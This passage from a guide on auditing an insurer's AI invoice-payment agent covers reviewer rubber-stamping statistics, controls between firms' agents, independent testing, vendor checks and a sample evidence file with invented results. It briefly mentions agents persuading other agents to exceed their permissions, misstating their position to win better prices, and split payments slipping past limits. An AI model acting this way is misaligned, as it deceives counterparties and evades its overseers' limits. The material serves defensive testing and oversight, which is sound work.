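The last test uses records that already exist. The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything, and a simple calculation shows how long a run of approvals has to be before it is suspicious. If 1% of requests are bad and a clerk catches 80% of those, the clerk should refuse about eight in 1,000. The chance of approving $k$ requests in a row is then

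$$(1-0.008)^k,$$

or about 45% for 100 requests and 0.8% for 600. A run of 100 approvals means nothing. A run of 600 needs an explanation, though the clerk may simply have had an unusually clean queue.

Speed is another clue, since a clerk who approves 80 requests in an hour cannot have spent three minutes on each. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking the age of the queue, the share of requests that reviewers escalate or overrule, and the share of planted errors they catch. No single measure is reliable. An experienced clerk may need only 20 seconds for a familiar invoice, and a clerk who knows that reviews are timed can leave a request open without reading it. Whenever possible, the tester should compare approvals with a record that the reviewer does not produce, such as the phone system's call log.

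For agents that make decisions about people, the result can have legal consequences. EthicAI cites draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, under which occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked.

### When one firm's agent deals with another's

These tests assume that the insurer controls every agent involved. Reid and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026 for Australia's industry department, is meant for cases where this may not be true. It divides systems into three groups by who governs them: those where one organisation governs all the agents, those where several organisations follow shared rules, and those where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

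An organisation can leave the first group without noticing. For example, if a garage starts using an agent to send invoices and answer queries, the insurer's agents are then dealing with an agent that the insurer neither chose nor tested.

Inside one organisation, the risks include errors that pass from agent to agent, private data that appears where it should not, and an agent that persuades another to do something the first is not allowed to do. When agents from two organisations deal with each other, each firm sees only its own agents and logs, and neither can reverse a completed transaction alone. The firms' interests may also conflict, so one agent might, for example, misstate its position to get a better price.

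The framework sorts controls by when they act. Prevention controls make a failure less likely, recovery controls detect it and limit the damage, and assurance activities check that the other two work. All three depend on basic infrastructure such as agent identities and logs.

| Type of control | Within one organisation | Added when organisations deal with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Fixed data fields instead of free text; narrower permissions each time an agent delegates | Agreed meanings for important terms; message formats that the shared system enforces |
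| Recovery | Rollback; time limits on sub-agents | Cancellation periods; a procedure for disputes; automatic halts across the shared system |
| Assurance | Planted errors; injected faults | Joint tests and joint attack exercises |

Suppose the garage's agent marks a repair as "complete" once the mechanic has fitted the parts, while the insurer's agent takes it to mean the customer has the car back. The insurer pays, and the garage then discovers that the car still does not start. Both agents worked as intended and would have passed their owners' tests. A fixed format would not prevent this, because the garage's agent filled in the field correctly. The two firms need to agree on what the word means, run a few test repairs through both systems, and allow either firm to cancel a payment within perhaps 24 hours.

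The framework is useful mainly because it identifies who can apply each control. The insurer can restrict its own agent today, but it needs the garage's consent for a cancellation period or a joint test. Evidence for some failures between firms comes from simulations, and the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents across organisations on purpose. Methods for testing whole groups of agents are also immature. A contract that provides for joint tests is still worth having, but the firms will have to design much of the testing themselves.

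### Who should test

The accounts team can run the automated tests every night, since it needs to know quickly if a rule has stopped working. Someone outside the team should choose the planted errors, the date of the stop drill and the sample of payments. That person should not report to the head of accounts payable or have built the controls, and should send the results to the audit committee without the accounts team editing them. EthicAI adds that such people need to be free of commercial targets and safe from retaliation when they disagree. It also recommends that someone independent check the agent's risk rating, because a team can escape strict oversight by rating its own agent as low-risk.

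Small firms may have nobody independent enough to test the controls. They could have two departments test each other's agents, or share the cost of an outside auditor with similar firms.

A second AI model can write test cases and look through logs, but it may not be independent of the agent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A model from another developer is therefore a better choice than a copy of the agent's own model, but a person should still check a sample of its judgements.

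#### What a firm can learn about a vendor's agent

A firm that buys an agent usually cannot inspect the model's training data or internal design, but it can ask for the model or system card, which describes intended uses, data and known limitations. The FSB's draft advises firms to include rights to information, audits and notice of changes in the contract. Some large banks also read vendors' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody has approved.

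A vendor needs an outside audit to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. But as EthicAI points out, the certificate covers the vendor's management system and does not establish that human oversight of a particular model is effective. A certified vendor could still sell the insurer an agent whose stop button takes 20 minutes to work.

The insurer can learn most by testing the product with its own rules and invoices. Before signing, it should ask for a test account, complete logs, advance notice of model changes and, if possible, the option to stay on the old version until it has finished testing the new one. It should also time how long the vendor takes to cut off the agent.

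If the vendor refuses, the FSB's draft suggests compensating controls, such as extra testing before launch, low-risk uses at first and stricter approval. Warranties and indemnities can also help, but they only provide compensation after the damage is done. If these measures leave too much risk, the firm can decline to use the product.

### When to repeat the tests

The FSB's draft has firms repeat pre-launch tests during use, and adjust how often they assess a system after changes to the model, its data or the conditions it works in. The insurer can match each test to what has changed:

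- A new model calls for fresh attempts to manipulate the agent, injected faults and new planted errors, because the model may make mistakes that reviewers have not seen before.
- A change to rules, tools or permissions calls for another round of forbidden requests, including ones that the change should not have affected.
- New clerks, a heavier workload or a redesigned screen call for another planted-error test.
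- A new payment system or bank calls for another stop drill and another restoration.

Gradual changes are easier to miss. A team might approve an agent for garage bills and a year later be using it for legal fees, even though nobody changed a setting. EthicAI recommends comparing an agent's approved purpose with its actual use over time. The insurer could do this every quarter by checking the list of suppliers paid. It should also run the stop drill at least twice a year, even if nothing has changed, because people leave and phone numbers go out of date.

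### An evidence file for the invoice agent

An evidence file should let another auditor repeat the tests. For each test, it should record the date, the tester, the versions of the model and rules, the raw results and any repairs. A summary for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented results.

| Control | Test | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | 72 forbidden requests in the safe copy, six repeated on the live system | 71 refused at first; three small payments on one invoice got past the limit; all refused after a repair | Works |
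| Review of payments | 60 planted errors over 20 days | 48 caught | Weaker than planned |
| Audit trail | 20 payments chosen from the bank statement | 19 fully explained; one entry lacked the screen that the clerk saw | Works, with a gap to repair |
| Stopping | Unannounced drill with the manager away | Last payment left after six minutes; the system rejected the token at once | Works |
| Restoring records | One damaged supplier record | Correct after 25 minutes, with later changes intact | Works |
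| Telephone check of new bank details | 110 real changes compared with call records; 20 planted forgeries | No call for 27 changes; five forgeries accepted | Fails |

The telephone check looked like the strongest human control on paper, because clerks had to type in the account number the supplier read out before the screen showed the number in the request. The software recorded a match for all 110 changes, so an auditor who read the procedure and sampled the log would have found nothing wrong.

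The telephone system had no record of a call for 27 of those changes. When a garage did not answer and the queue was long, clerks opened the emailed request in another program and copied the account number from it, so the software compared the forger's number with itself.

The other controls would not make up for this failure. Payments to the forger would match the supplier record and stay far below the ceiling for recently changed accounts, and a quick stop would not help until somebody noticed the fraud.

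The insurer can keep using the agent to read and match invoices and to pay known suppliers whose bank details have not changed. It should plan on reviewers catching 80% of errors, and have customers confirm repairs before it pays for them.

Staff should immediately hold payments to the 27 unconfirmed accounts and call those suppliers the same day, using telephone numbers from before the change requests. Until the insurer has repaired the check, a second clerk should confirm every new change to bank details by telephone before any money goes to the account. The repaired software should require a call record from the telephone system and prevent the clerk who makes the call from opening the request.

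The tester should then plant 30 more forgeries. If the clerks catch all of them, the true failure rate is probably below 10%. That is still high for a mistake that can cost €80,000, so even then the insurer should hold the first payment to any changed account until someone outside the accounts team has confirmed the details with the supplier.
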